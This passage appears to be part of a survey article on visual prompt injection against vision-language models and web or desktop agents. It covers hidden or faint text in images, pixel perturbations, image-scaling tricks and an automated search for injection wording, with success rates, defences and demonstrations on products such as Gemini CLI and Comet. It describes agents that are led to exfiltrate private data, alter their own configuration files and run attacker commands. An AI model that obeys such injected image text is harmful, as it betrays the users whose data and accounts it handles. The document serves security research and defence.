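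The criterion for success was loose, though. A judge model scored the similarity between the reply and the target sentence from 0 to 1, and anything above 0.3 counted as a success. The average score on GPT-4o was 0.339 over all attempts, so the successful ones can't have averaged more than about 0.46. The attack was more precise when the target was "None of the above", a stock answer to a multiple-choice question. It worked 82% of the time on GPT-4o with an average similarity of 0.82, so nearly every success was a close match. A transferred perturbation can evidently make a model give a very short reply, at least one that it might plausibly have given anyway.

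| Test | What counted as success | Rate on commercial models |
|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | A description at least half similar to that of the target picture | 56–82% |
| Ding and colleagues, stock answer | Similarity above 0.3 to a four-word reply | 2–82% |
| Ding and colleagues, recommendation | Similarity above 0.3 to a short sentence | 7–81% |
| CoTTA as tested by Chen and colleagues | An exact tool call | 0–10% |

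The models differ between the rows, so the criterion may not explain the whole drop. But length alone makes a large drop likely. If each token had a 70% chance of being correct, an attack would usually succeed in changing a one-word label, but a 30-token call would be entirely correct only about once in 44,000 attempts. Chen and colleagues point out that small differences in how models split text into tokens or format a conversation can spoil an exact string.

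*VisInject* (Liu and Lao, 2026) measured both how often an attack changed a model's reply and how often it introduced the content the attacker wanted. The study used images meant to produce seven target phrases and collected 6,615 pairs of replies, with and without the attack, from four small open-weight VLMs. The attack changed the reply in 66.4% of pairs. In only 0.756% of pairs did the reply contain anything related to the target phrase, and two replies contained the phrase itself. In one case, an image meant to make the model ask for a card number instead led it to describe a scanned bill as a payment receipt with an account number and bank details.

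Liu and Lao optimised the images on the same four models they tested, so the experiment didn't measure transfer between models. After optimising each image, they passed it through a second program, which converted it into faint noise for an ordinary photo. They think the exact wording was lost in that conversion. An attacker who optimises the final picture directly would do better. Liu and Lao's one attempt on a commercial model, GPT-4o, failed.

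Some studies of web agents give the model an easier task, which may help the attacks transfer. *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution* (2026), for example, includes transfer tests in which the agent only has to choose the wrong item from a labelled set. *MIRAGE* (2026), another attack on web agents, keeps its changes small and imperceptible, but its developers acknowledge that this limits transfer to models they can't inspect.

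### A stricter test for written instructions

Chen and colleagues argue that most earlier attacks on commercial models left out something that makes real attacks hard. Their own attack, Repeat-After-Me, had to meet four conditions:

1. The user makes a specific, realistic request about the image, which competes with the injected text.
2. The attacker controls only the image.
3. The attacker chooses a concrete harmful outcome in advance, so merely confusing the model doesn't count.
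4. The attacker has only black-box access to the model.

The user requests were 100 questions about scanned documents from the public dataset DocVQA. In one scenario, the system prompt contained a fictional person's private details and an instruction not to reveal them. The attacker succeeded if the reply included the particular detail they wanted, such as a health condition. In the other scenario, the model had a tool and an instruction to call it only if the user's request required it. The attacker succeeded only if the model called that tool in its native format with exactly the right arguments.

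Conventional injections tell the model to drop the user's task and do something else. Injections written for the experiments in the style of VPI-Bench, a benchmark for computer-use agents, never extracted private data from the three commercial models. Repeat-After-Me instead uses text on the image to give the model the beginning of its answer and ask it to start there. The model can still answer the user's question afterwards, so the injected request conflicts less with the user's.

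The supplied beginning can be the tool call itself. An attacker seeking private data doesn't know the answer, so the image supplies only the opening of a sentence that would contain it. After that opening, the private detail is the natural continuation for the model to write.

The wording still has to get past the model's training, and the team automated the search for wording that could. In each round, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 32 variants. The software placed each one on the document and sent the document to the target model, and Claude scored the responses from 1 to 10. The best variant became the starting point for the next round. The search stopped at the first success or after 50 rounds (1,600 queries). The team used an exact check, not Claude's score, to decide whether the attack had succeeded. They also kept a library of 32 phrasings based on earlier successes.

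### Results by model

The table gives the full attack's success rates for private data, and the success rates for tool calls as the team added each part of the method.

| Target model | Private data, full attack | Tool call, conventional instruction | Tool call, answer's start supplied | Tool call, with library | Tool call, full attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90% | 0% | 4% | 6% | 47% |
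| GPT-5.5 | 99% | 9% | 6% | 6% | 47% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 18% | 32% | 75% | 85% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 100% | 24% | 78% | 85% | 96% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 100% | 0% | 41% | 82% | 100% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 82% | 1% | 29% | 51% | 85% |

The 31.7% average for tool calls without any rewording comes mostly from the open-weight models. On the three commercial models the average was 14%, and on GPT-5.5 the new phrasing did slightly worse than a conventional instruction. For Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, nearly all the success came from the search. (The library column is a little flattering, because the team built the final library from these same attack runs.)

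When the attack worked, the median search took 17 rounds (about 540 queries) on Claude Opus 4.7, 12 rounds (about 380 queries) on GPT-5.5, and one round on Gemini 3.1 Pro. An attacker needs only access to the same model, not the victim's account, but the queries cost money. With 100 tasks, a figure of 47% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points.

The rates for private data are higher partly because the task is easier, since the detail only has to appear somewhere in the reply and the model doesn't have to get any syntax right. They are also weaker evidence about theft, because a reply on the user's own screen doesn't reach the attacker. The details were fictional and already in the system prompt, whereas an attack on a real mailbox would first have to make the agent search for private details.

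Embrace The Red's *Breaking Opus 4.7 with ChatGPT (Hacking Claude's Memory)* describes a puzzle image that made Claude Opus 4.7 save false facts about the user in 5 of 10 tries, even though the user's only request was a vague "analyze this".

### When the attacker can't rehearse

The 47% and 85% rates apply when the attacker can tune the attack on the target model with the user's actual question and document. Chen and colleagues relaxed these conditions one at a time. Images tuned on Claude Opus 4.7 made GPT-5.5 call the tool 20% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 39% of the time, a little under half the rates from direct tuning. When the team kept the model the same but moved the finished line of text to a different document with a different question, the rates were 30% on GPT-5.5 and 56% on Gemini.

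These success rates are far higher than those for transferred perturbations, presumably because the written instruction uses ordinary words that every model can read. An attacker who posts an image on the web may not know the model or the question, so would probably do worse than either test suggests.

The attack's success also depends on how visible the line is. On Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, the attack worked best with a prominent line at the top of the page. Moving it to the centre cut success from 47% to 18% on Claude and to 0% on GPT-5.5, and small type reduced success nearly as much. When the team faded the line's background until it almost matched the page, both models stopped complying, but Gemini 3.1 Pro still made the call 77% of the time. A careful user could therefore notice the line in attacks that work on Claude and GPT-5.5, while Gemini could follow an instruction that the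 user would have trouble seeing.

### Simple defences against the same images

The team retested the successful images against seven basic defences. Two add a warning to the system prompt, and two degrade the image to blur the writing. The other three use a second model to extract the document's text and give it to the target model along with the image. The table gives tool-call success rates.

| Defence | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
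|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 47% | 85% |
| Warning to treat text in images as data | 36% | 11% | 14% |
| Warning to call tools only when the user asks | 46% | 8% | 18% |
| Heavy JPEG compression | 21% | 24% | 65% |
| Halving the resolution and enlarging again | 4% | 25% | 57% |
| Extracted text with suspected injections removed | 38% | 19% | 46% |
| The same, plus a warning about the image | 32% | 3% | 16% |
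| All extracted text, between two notices that it is untrusted | 21% | 6% | 5% |

A defence that protects one model may do little for another. A warning about tools left GPT-5.5 almost as vulnerable as before but cut Claude's rate by more than four-fifths, while blurring showed roughly the opposite pattern. These figures are also optimistic, because the team didn't rerun the search with the defences on. An attacker could do so and look for a line that survived the blurring or got around the warning.

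### A change that lasts: the OpenClaw test

OpenClaw is an open-source assistant that runs on its owner's machine and can take messages from chat services such as Discord. Chen and colleagues simulated an OpenClaw agent in a Discord channel where a stranger posts a message with an image attached. OpenClaw's developers expect this kind of abuse, so the software wraps outside messages in warnings and includes an instruction that the model should not follow commands in those messages.

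The attacker wanted the agent to use its file-writing tool to add a sentence to one of OpenClaw's own configuration files. The sentence would permit something the owner hadn't allowed, such as running commands from a certain website. The agent also had to write nothing else, so that nobody in the channel would see a suspicious reply.

With text alone, even after a long adaptive search, the attack never worked on GPT-5.5 and worked 32% of the time on Gemini 3.1 Pro. With a simpler text message and an optimised image, it worked 90% of the time on GPT-5.5 and 100% of the time on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

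The effect lasts because OpenClaw loads those files into the system prompt each time it starts. Until someone removes the attacker's sentence, the agent treats it as one of its standing instructions. The attacker can delete the original message and later send a request that the agent now treats as approved. The team also sent one of the images, with its text message, to a real OpenClaw agent, which downloaded and ran the team's script.

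The 90% and 100% figures shouldn't be compared with the 47% and 85% for document questions, because here the stranger wrote the accompanying message, and its closing sentences made what followed look like the owner's words. The owner also made no request that competed with the image. The image was not tested alone, so its contribution can't be separated from that of the text. The test does show that defences which hold up fairly well against text can fail once the attacker adds an image.

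### Newer models

Companies have since released successors to all three commercial models, and Jia and colleagues were testing some of them in August 2026. Their results suggest that newer models are still easy to mislead about what a picture shows, but they don't show how often Repeat-After-Me would now trigger a tool call. The method adapts to its target, so an attacker could run the search again on a newer model, perhaps with a stronger model writing the variants. But better training could make the search fail more often or cost more.

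Where the image appears in the conversation may also matter. Chen and colleagues put it in the user's message, as when someone uploads a document. They expect the attack to be weaker when the image arrives as a tool result, but didn't test this.

*MemHarmBench* (November 2026) reports tests of a newer model, Claude Haiku 5.5, running in Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. The agent read images of simulated shopping, travel, code and reference pages, some of which contained injected text. In one case, a page gave three options scores of 92, 71 and 58, and the injection labelled the lowest-scoring one as the team's preference. The agent adopted the injected content in 96 of 240 cases (40%), compared with 6 of 240 when the images were clean. Each case ran once, with no search for more effective wording. When the same words arrived as text, the agent adopted them in 102 cases.

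On this test, putting the words in a picture gave the model almost no protection. Chen and colleagues got a different result with conventional instructions, but this test's injected content required much less of the agent. An agent can accept a false label as a fact about the page without obeying an order or writing an exact call to an unrelated tool.

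## Tests of web and desktop agents in simulated environments

Most of the experiments so far ended once the model wrote its reply. In a working agent, the runtime still has to find a command in that reply, match it to a button or field, and carry it out. An attack can fail at any of these steps, and researchers judge success at different steps. In one set of tests, the same attack succeeded 84.5% of the time by one measure and 20.3% by another.

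### From screenshot to click

Suppose a user asks an agent to buy a cheap, brightly coloured guitar. The agent opens a shop's results page, where one of the guitars belongs to a dishonest seller. *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution* divides what happens next into four stages:

1. The runtime takes a screenshot and lists the candidate elements, which are the things on the page that the agent could click or fill in. Each one gets a label, such as a letter or a number.
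2. The VLM receives the request, the screenshot and the list, and writes a reply. It often explains its choice before naming an action and a label.
3. The runtime extracts the command, such as a click on candidate 21, and discards the explanation.
4. The runtime looks up which element has that label, clicks it and takes a new screenshot.

Computer-use agents have no candidate list and give screen coordinates instead. *MIP against Agent* (Aichberger, Paren and colleagues, 2025) describes desktop agents that combine the two approaches. A separate program draws numbered boxes on the screenshot and describes each one in text. The model can reply with several lines of code, which the runtime turns into clicks and keystrokes.

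A picture can interfere at the first stage if the agent uses a captioning model, which describes each image in words for the main model. At the second stage, it can make the main model more likely to choose the seller's guitar. It has no direct influence on the last two stages, but the attack still depends on them. A reply with the right words in the wrong format produces no click. Labels can also change each time the page loads. If the seller's guitar moves from candidate 3 to candidate 5, a picture that always makes the model choose candidate 3 will lead the agent to pick another seller's guitar.

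The picture changes before it reaches the model. In *EnvInjection*, Wang, Bloch and colleagues (2025) point out that the colours in a screenshot depend on the monitor's colour profile, and that agents usually resize it. When the team put optimised pixels into a web page without allowing for the colour conversion, the attack failed completely.

### One attack, three success rates

In *AgentHijack*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured separately whether an attack produced the target text, a valid action and the real effect. They optimised a 700 × 500 pixel patch for each of five open models, changing each colour value by at most about 32/255. They then placed the patches on a software project page or a copy of a technical blog.

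The agent had a harmless task that involved opening a terminal, a window for typing commands. The patch was designed to make the agent type a different command, such as one that would copy the user's private login key, delete a folder of course notes or stop a VPN. Combining 15 such goals with two pages and four harmless tasks gave 120 cases per model.

| Model | Target text | Valid action | Real effect |
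|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 89.2% | 66.7% | 55.8% |
| Aguvis-7B | 83.3% | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 70.8% | 43.3% | 14.2% |
| EvoCUA-8B | 79.2% | 50.0% | 6.7% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 100.0% | 25.0% | 0.0% |
| All 600 cases | 84.5% | 47.0% | 20.3% |

UI-TARS produced the target text every time, but the attack never affected the computer because the agent clicked in the wrong places or repeated itself. On text alone, it would rank as the most vulnerable of the five. The team measured the text on saved screenshots and the other two outcomes on live pages, so the drop from the first outcome to the second also includes any damage the browser did to the patch.

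Even the 20.3% figure should be treated with caution, because 67 of the 122 successes came from one small model. All the harmless tasks required a terminal, so the malicious command was less out of place than it would be during an online shopping task. For the login key, the test checked only that a copy had appeared in a folder the attacker chose. The attacker would still have needed a way to send it out.

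In one successful run, the agent opened a terminal, copied the file and then continued installing the program the user had asked for, so a user who checked a minute later would have seen nothing unusual.

The patch's success also depended heavily on its position. In a separate check, it produced the target text in 11 of 12 attempts at the position used in training and in none of 96 attempts at eight surrounding positions.

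### One product picture on a changing page

WebMirage, the attack in *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution*, gets around this by moving the image during training. The attacker controls only one image, such as a product photo or a profile picture, and can't change the page's code, the user's request or the other listings, but has full access to the agent's code and its open-weight VLM before the attack.

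The software first finds the places on the page where the picture could appear, such as the other positions in a grid of products. At each training step it picks one of these places, fills the others with competing pictures and rebuilds the candidate list. It also changes the target label to the one that the seller's listing now has. It then looks for a change δ to the picture, limited to 16/255 per colour value, that minimises the average of

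−(1/K) Σ<sub>j</sub> log P(y<sub>j</sub> | earlier tokens, I(δ, s, z), q<sub>s</sub>)

Here, s is the place, z is the set of competing pictures, and I is the resulting screenshot. The text input q<sub>s</sub> includes the rebuilt candidate list. The y<sub>j</sub> are K tokens from the target reply, chosen because they affect what the browser does.

The developers find those tokens with a program that traces the model's reply through the agent's code and records which parts reach the browser. This cut the average target from 88 tokens to 9.5 and raised the success rate from 70.4% to 91.9%. Most of the full target was explanation that the agent would have discarded.

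The developers ran 2,250 tasks, of which 540 were on a simulated shop and 1,710 were on 13 public websites, including Amazon, Airbnb and the care marketplace Care.com. On the public sites they replaced the picture only in their own browser, so no real customer saw it. They kept only tasks that the agent had completed without the attack and in which it had chosen a different listing. An attack counted as a success only if the browser clicked the attacker's listing, so every success changed the agent's decision. The success rate averaged 91.9% across four agent set-ups, ranging from 85.4% to 96.2%.

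These rates are for page arrangements that the software had used in training. On new arrangements, success fell by 1.6 to 4.8 percentage points for shopping, accommodation and tutoring sites and by 5.2 to 8.1 points for home services. In a harder test with new competitors and three changes of position, success averaged 80.0%. Rewording the user's request lowered success from 94.1% to 89.8%. The picture's size mattered more, and in a controlled test success rose from 62.8% when the picture filled 2% of the screenshot to 97.4% when it filled 10%.

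As in earlier experiments, the attacks transferred mainly between similar models. Images optimised on one VLM worked 81% to 94% of the time on close relatives, such as a newer version of the same model, but only 4.5% to 24% of the time on models with a different design, all of them open-weight.

The developers also reran three earlier attacks, counting only clicks that the browser carried out. The best of them, a white-box attack called Chameleon, had an average success rate of 17.4%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the older attacks because the developers had to adapt them to a different task. Chameleon originally made agents open a web address, and another attack, EIA, made them type private information into forms. The low scores show that these attacks don't work well when pages and labels change, but the original success rates may still be correct.

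### What this means for purchases and bookings

WebMirage changes which listing an agent chooses when a user asks it to choose one. It rarely starts an unrelated purchase; when the attacker's listing was visible but irrelevant to the request, agents selected it only 1.8% to 3.0% of the time. The likely victim is someone who asks for a guitar and gets the wrong one, perhaps one that is worse or more expensive. On a care site, the agent might choose a babysitter more for her altered photo than for her experience.

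After selecting the attacker's listing, the agents seldom reconsidered. SeeAct, one of the research agents tested, selected the listing in 90.0% of runs and completed the purchase, booking or choice of provider in 86.9% of all runs. In 265 runs it selected the listing but didn't finish. Login requirements stopped 115 of these, pop-ups 84 and loading problems 41. In the remaining 25, out of roughly 7,700 runs in which it had selected the listing, the agent strayed from the task without being blocked.

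This also explains why three existing defences had little effect. WebSentinel looks for malicious instructions in the page's text, but the page contained no injected instructions, and the attack still succeeded 86.5% of the time. With a consistency check that compares separately written captions with the agent's own reading of the pictures, the success rate was 90.5%. WebGuard judges how risky each proposed action is, but clicking on a guitar was a reasonable action, and the success rate was 91.9%.

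Measures aimed more directly at the attack worked better but made the agent worse at ordinary tasks. Adding strong random noise to every product picture halved the attack's success rate to 45.7%, but accuracy on ordinary tasks fell from 100% to 58.5%. Replacing simple labels with random six-character codes cut the attack's success rate on shopping tasks from 93.8% to 11.7%, but the agents then completed only 15.9% of ordinary tasks. The developers suggest that training models to use such codes might restore their accuracy, but nobody yet knows whether the protection would survive that training.

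### An open component inside a closed agent

An agent can be open to a white-box attack even if its main model is secret. In *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents*, Wu, Shah and colleagues (2024) wrote 200 adversarial tasks for VisualWebArena, a set of working copies of a shop, a forum and a classified-advertising site. The attacker was an ordinary user of the site who could alter one picture, which filled less than 5% of the screenshot. Depending on the task, the attacker tried to make the agent get a detail about a product wrong, such as its colour or price, or take an action, such as adding an item to the basket or leaving a comment. A script checked the final state of the site or the agent's answer.

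Many of these agents used an open-weight captioning model. Wu and colleagues optimised the picture until the caption contained their instruction, which the main model then received as text. With GPT-4V as the main model, the attack succeeded 67% of the time. With the newer GPT-4o, 92% of the captions contained the attacker's message, but only 31% of the attacks succeeded. The researchers suspect that the success rate fell because GPT-4o was trained to give untrusted text less authority.

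Without the open captioning model, the attackers had to rely on transfer from several versions of CLIP. Their attacks on GPT-4o succeeded 19% of the time when it wrote its own captions and 10% when it used only the screenshot. Both models are now old, but a developer can still weaken the protection that secret weights provide by adding an open component.

Adding a second check can also make attacks more successful. Wu and colleagues tested an agent with an evaluator, a model that reviews the finished work and can trigger another attempt. The attack success rate fell from 31% to 25% when the evaluator received a clean caption, but rose to 36% when it received the altered one. With the altered caption, the evaluator approved some of the attacker's actions and rejected some correct ones.

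### Pop-ups and other visible instructions

An attacker can also simply put instructions where the agent will read them. A well-known attack from 2024 added pop-ups to the screen with instructions to click on them. According to Aichberger and colleagues, agents clicked them and became much more likely to fail at their original tasks.

A click isn't necessarily harmful, however. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, note that the pop-up study counted clicks but didn't track what happened afterward. They separately record whether an agent reaches the attacker's page, interacts with it and completes the harmful action.

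*VPI-Bench* (Cao, Lim and colleagues, 2025) measured both whether agents attempted a harmful task and whether they completed it. The researchers built 306 test pages modelled on Amazon, Booking.com, BBC News, Messenger and an email service. Pop-ups, chat messages or emails on these pages contained instructions to do such things as upload or delete a private file. Three AI models judged each run by majority vote, and their verdicts matched human labels 98% of the time for attempts and 95% for completion.

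The table shows attempted and completed attacks for three of the agents.

| Agent | Amazon | Booking.com | BBC | Messenger | Email |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, computer-use | 47.8% / 31.7% | 59.4% / 36.7% | 19.4% / 16.7% | 59.0% / 46.2% | 38.5% / 37.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, browser-use | 100% / 100% | 100% / 98.3% | 100% / 96.5% | 23.3% / 16.7% | 41.7% / 36.7% |
| GPT-5, browser-use | 100% / 96.5% | 100% / 84.2% | 100% / 96.5% | 80.0% / 76.7% | 56.7% / 50.0% |

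Only the computer-use results clearly concern images, because browser-use agents could also read the instructions as text in the pages' HTML. Unlike the Claude browser-use agent, the computer-use version ran with extra protection from Anthropic, and many of its test cases required access to the user's machine. The gap between them therefore doesn't measure how much safer it is to give an agent only a screenshot.

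The user's request strongly affected how often the agent attempted the attacker's task. Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted it in 96.7% of cases when asked to reply to emails, and in 16.7% when asked to summarise them. A request to send something stands out less when the agent is already writing and sending messages.

These models date from 2024 and 2025. Later models may resist plain instructions better, as they did in the tests by Chen and colleagues, but there they only had to answer a question about a document, not work through a website.

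### Whole pages, wallpapers and advert slots

The attacker in *EnvInjection* has much more control than the one in the VisualWebArena tests. *WAInjectBench* (2025), a benchmark for injection detectors, classifies the *EnvInjection* attacker as a website owner and the VisualWebArena attacker as a malicious user. The owner can change every pixel of the page by adding code to it.

Wang and colleagues, who later renamed their attack WebInject, train a neural network to imitate each monitor's colour conversion so that gradients can pass through it. They optimise the pixels over many likely requests, several monitors and invented action histories. On an agent using Google's open-weight Gemma-3, their attack's success rate was 91 percentage points higher than the best earlier method's.

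Aichberger and colleagues let the attacker control only part of the screen, such as a desktop wallpaper or an image in a social media post. Their malicious image patches are meant to make the agent write a complete program of several commands, such as one that sends private files to the attacker. The patch must leave the numbered boxes and their descriptions unchanged, because changing them would give the model a different input from the one used in optimisation. The team found that patches could work with new requests, new screen layouts and several agents. The patches in *AgentHijack* failed when moved, but Liu and colleagues had trained each one in a fixed position.

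*MIRAGE*, which is unrelated to WebMirage, confines the attacker to an area of about 300 × 300 pixels, such as an advert slot. It uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator that turns noise into pictures. The software adds some noise to the original advert and then removes it step by step, steering each step towards a picture that makes the agent name the action the attacker wants. It also adjusts the darkest 30% of the pixels, where people are less likely to see a change. Making one picture takes about an hour.

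In 163 tasks with SeeAct and four open-weight models, the model named the action and element the attacker wanted 70% to 97% of the time. The developers used saved screenshots and scored the model's output, so no browser carried out the actions. They acknowledge that success drops at a different screen resolution, although training on several resolutions might help. Pictures optimised on another model succeeded 8.4% of the time on GPT-5.4 and 13.2% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. A plain written instruction in the same area worked 13.5% of the time on GPT-5.4, so on that model the hour of optimisation made the picture less conspicuous but did not raise the success rate.

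The developers also reran two of the older attacks on SeeAct with the same models. Pop-ups produced the right action and element 3.7% to 9.8% of the time. Their reconstruction of WebInject did so 17% to 75% of the time, even though it could alter the whole page.

In Agent Smith, an older simulation from 2024, an altered image compromised one agent, and the harmful behaviour then spread through a network of agents that could retrieve stored images. Aichberger and colleagues note that the attacker could alter the whole image and feed it directly to the model. The simulation is best seen as an early warning about agents that share images, because the attack did not have to work through a web page or a screenshot.

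### The designs side by side

| Test | What the attacker controls | Access | What counts as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | One product picture | White-box for the captioning model; otherwise transfer | Final state of the site, or the agent's answer | 10–67% |
| Pop-up attack, rerun in *MIRAGE* | A visible pop-up | Black-box | Model names the right action and element | 3.7–9.8% on SeeAct |
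| Cao and colleagues, computer-use | Text in a pop-up, message or email | Black-box | Agent completes the harmful task | 0–51% |
| Cao and colleagues, browser-use | The same, also readable in the HTML | Black-box | Agent completes the harmful task | 17–100% |
| WebInject | Every pixel of a page | White-box | Agent's next action | At least 91% on Gemma-3 |
| Aichberger and colleagues | A patch of the screen | White-box | Model writes a complete harmful program | Worked with new requests and layouts |
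| *MIRAGE* | An advert slot | White-box | Model names the right action and element | 70–97% on SeeAct |
| Liu and colleagues | A patch in a fixed position | White-box | A change to files, settings or services | 20.3% |
| WebMirage | One picture in a listing | White-box | Browser clicks the attacker's listing | 91.9% |

The last two rows differ by more than 70 percentage points, even though both count what the agent did. WebMirage needs one click on an item that fits the user's request, while *AgentHijack* needs the agent to open a terminal and type a command the user didn't ask for. A single click is also much easier for a small open-weight model to perform.

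### What the simulations leave out

These success rates apply only once an agent has encountered the attack. Wu and colleagues started each run on the page with the altered picture, and Cao and colleagues sent their agents to the test pages. An attacker on a real site would first have to get the listing into the search results or the message into the inbox, and the researchers did not estimate how often that would happen.

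A real website may also alter the picture. The WebMirage tests swapped images inside the test browser, which skipped any compression or resizing that a shop applies to uploads. Ordinary JPEG compression cut the success rate to 75.2% in a separate test, which suggests that such processing would weaken the attack but not stop it. An attacker who knew how the site processed images could include that step in training.

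Most of the agents were research systems without the safeguards of a commercial product. Such a product might block certain sites, watch for suspicious behaviour or ask the user before making a payment. Account checks were also weaker than in ordinary use. Login pages stopped some WebMirage runs, but the results show only how far agents got and don't establish whether a bank would have approved the charge. *AgentHijack* ran its tests on disposable virtual machines with invented files.

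Finally, no user was watching the agents in these tests. Cao and colleagues assume that the user has walked away, and they concede that a person would usually notice their pop-ups and messages. Altered pictures are harder to spot. In the user study for *MIRAGE*, 30 people compared pairs of screenshots and picked the one that looked malicious. They chose the MIRAGE version in only 22 of 300 comparisons, but the other screenshot always contained a more obvious attack, so we can't tell from the study how many people would notice the advert by itself. With WebMirage, even an attentive user might see only an agent buying an ordinary guitar.

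## Demonstrations on deployed products and the private data they exposed

Security researchers test attacks on deployed products to find out whether they get past real image processing, permissions and filters, which simulated tests can't establish. One successful run proves that the whole chain can work: the instruction gets in, the model follows it, the runtime makes the call and the data reaches the attacker. It doesn't give an attack success rate, because researchers pick the product, settings and wording, and may publish only the version that worked. It also doesn't show that anyone was harmed, and none of the cases below has a known victim.

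Four of these cases began with an image and the others with text. The text cases are relevant because private data can leave a product in the same ways whatever form the injected instruction took.

### Text that appears when a picture shrinks

In an August 2025 demonstration on Gemini CLI, Trail of Bits used a picture to steal a user's calendar data. The attack relied on text that became legible only when the software shrank the picture.

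The trick is older than today's VLMs. The Spanish security blog El lado del mal (2026), in *Prompt Injection con Advesarial Preprocesing Attacks en Imágenes usando Anamorpher*, traces it to a 2019 conference paper, *Seeing is Not Believing*. In the blog's example, a picture of sheep becomes a picture of a white wolf when a program scales it down. Early attacks mainly targeted computer vision systems that accepted pictures of only one size.

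The simplest way to shrink a picture is to keep some pixels and discard the rest, a method called nearest-neighbour interpolation. If a service reduces a picture from 4096 × 4096 pixels to 1024 × 1024 this way, it keeps one pixel from each 4 × 4 block, so the model receives only about 1 million of the original 16.8 million pixels (6.25%). An attacker can use those pixels to spell out an instruction and leave the rest as an ordinary photo. The bigger the reduction, the fewer pixels the attacker has to change. If each side shrinks to an eighth of its length, the service keeps one pixel in 64, or 1.6%.

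Other methods blend neighbouring pixels. Trail of Bits explains its attack using bicubic interpolation, which calculates each new pixel from the 16 pixels around the matching point in the original. If all 16 counted equally, the small copy would be a fair average of the large one and the attacker would have little to exploit. But they don't. In OpenCV, a widely used image library, the rounded weights for an exact fourfold reduction are:

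```
 0.01  -0.06  -0.06   0.01
-0.06   0.35   0.35  -0.06
-0.06   0.35   0.35  -0.06
 0.01  -0.06  -0.06   0.01
```

The four middle pixels largely determine the new pixel's value. Suppose the whole block is black, with a value of 0, and the attacker raises those four to 71 on the usual scale from 0 to 255. The new pixel's value is then about 4 × 0.35 × 71, or 100, while the original block's average rises only to 4 × 71 / 16, or about 18. The model therefore receives a clearly visible patch where a person looking at the full-size picture sees something close to black.

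Trail of Bits hides its text in the dark areas of a picture for this reason. Its software looks for the change δ that minimises

‖S(x + δ) − t‖²

where x is the original picture, S is the shrinking method and t is the small picture the attacker wants the model to see. In the team's example, the dark background turns red in the small copy while the letters stay black, so the text stands out.

The attacker has to know which method the product uses to shrink images. Nearest-neighbour, bilinear and bicubic interpolation each need a different picture, and two libraries can implement the same method differently. Some libraries smooth the picture as they shrink it, so each pixel in the result depends on more of the original pixels, which makes the attack harder. The researchers identified each product's method by giving it images of checkerboards, concentric circles and slanted edges and examining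 the distortions. They also released Anamorpher, a free tool that makes pictures for all three methods. A picture made for one product may show nothing unusual in another, and a company could break an attack by accident when it updates its image processing.

### From the picture to the calendar

The hidden text could do damage because every tool call through the Zapier connector ran without asking the user for confirmation. The connector was an MCP server, a program that offers tools to a model in a standard format, and its default configuration marked it as trusted in Gemini CLI's settings. With confirmation on, the same picture might still have misled the model, but the user could have refused the call.

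Google and the researchers disagree about who is responsible. According to AllMind AI's *Honey, I shrunk the image and now I'm pwned*, a summary of a news report, Google acknowledged the findings but said they weren't a security vulnerability in its default configuration, because users first had to override the safe settings. Trail of Bits also describes its set-up as a default, and both descriptions can be accurate because Google meant the defaults of Gemini CLI and the researchers meant those of the Zapier connector. A user who accepted the connector's standard settings could lose the protection without realising it.

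Google's answer also addresses only the data theft, since the difference between what the user sees and what the model receives didn't depend on the Zapier setting. The researchers also got resizing attacks to work on Gemini's web interface, its API, Google Assistant on an Android phone, and Genspark, another company's AI product. They describe data theft in detail only for Gemini CLI, so the other demonstrations are better evidence that hidden text can reach a model than that private data can be stolen.

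Trail of Bits recommends that developers limit the size of uploads instead of shrinking pictures. If a product has to alter a picture, it should show the user the version that the model will receive, even in a command-line program. The researchers advise against switching to a shrinking method that seems harder to attack, because the problem isn't limited to the three methods they studied.

These measures would not stop an instruction that is small or faint at full size. The researchers think the strongest defence is to design the whole system so that text in an image cannot start a sensitive tool call without the user's explicit confirmation.

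### Faint text in a browser screenshot

Comet, a web browser from the AI company Perplexity, has an assistant that can open pages and act on them. Users can take a screenshot of a page and ask the assistant about it. In October 2025, *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, by Chaikin and Sahib, showed that the assistant would follow instructions written in faint light blue on a yellow background. Chaikin and Sahib work for Brave, which makes a competing browser.

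The software developer Simon Willison describes the demonstration in a blog post of the same name. The picture showed a yellow wall with wooden shutters, and the user asked who the author was. The injected text sent the assistant to the user's Perplexity account page to find their email address. The assistant then opened a page on another site with the email address in the URL, so the site's owner could read it in the server logs. Meanwhile, the assistant's panel showed a reply about reading the attached file and looking for information on the author.

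The way the assistant got the email address is more worrying than the leak of the address itself. Browsers normally enforce the same-origin policy, which stops one website's code from reading data on another. Chaikin and Sahib point out that this policy doesn't help when an assistant acts for the user, because the assistant can visit any site where the user is logged in. They demonstrated a leak of more sensitive data on another AI browser, Fellou, using visible text on a web page. The user only asked Fellou to go to the page, but it then opened Gmail, read the subject of a recent message and sent it out in a web address.

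The researchers couldn't tell how Comet read the faint text, because the browser isn't open source. A separate text-recognition program may have extracted the words and passed them to the main model as text. If so, the attack resembles the one on captioning models in the VisualWebArena tests, and any training that taught the main model to distrust text in images would not have helped.

Brave reported the problem on 1 October, told Perplexity the next day that it planned to publish, and released the details on 21 October. Willison noted that it was unclear from Brave's post whether Perplexity or Fellou had fixed the problems. Earlier, in August 2025, Brave had shown that text in a Reddit post could make Comet collect the user's email address and a login code from Gmail. Perplexity's fixes for that attack were later defeated, according to Willison. In a separate audit, Trail of Bits found four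 injection techniques that could make Comet send out private Gmail data. The techniques used fake security mechanisms, fake system instructions and fake user requests.

### Pictures in code repositories

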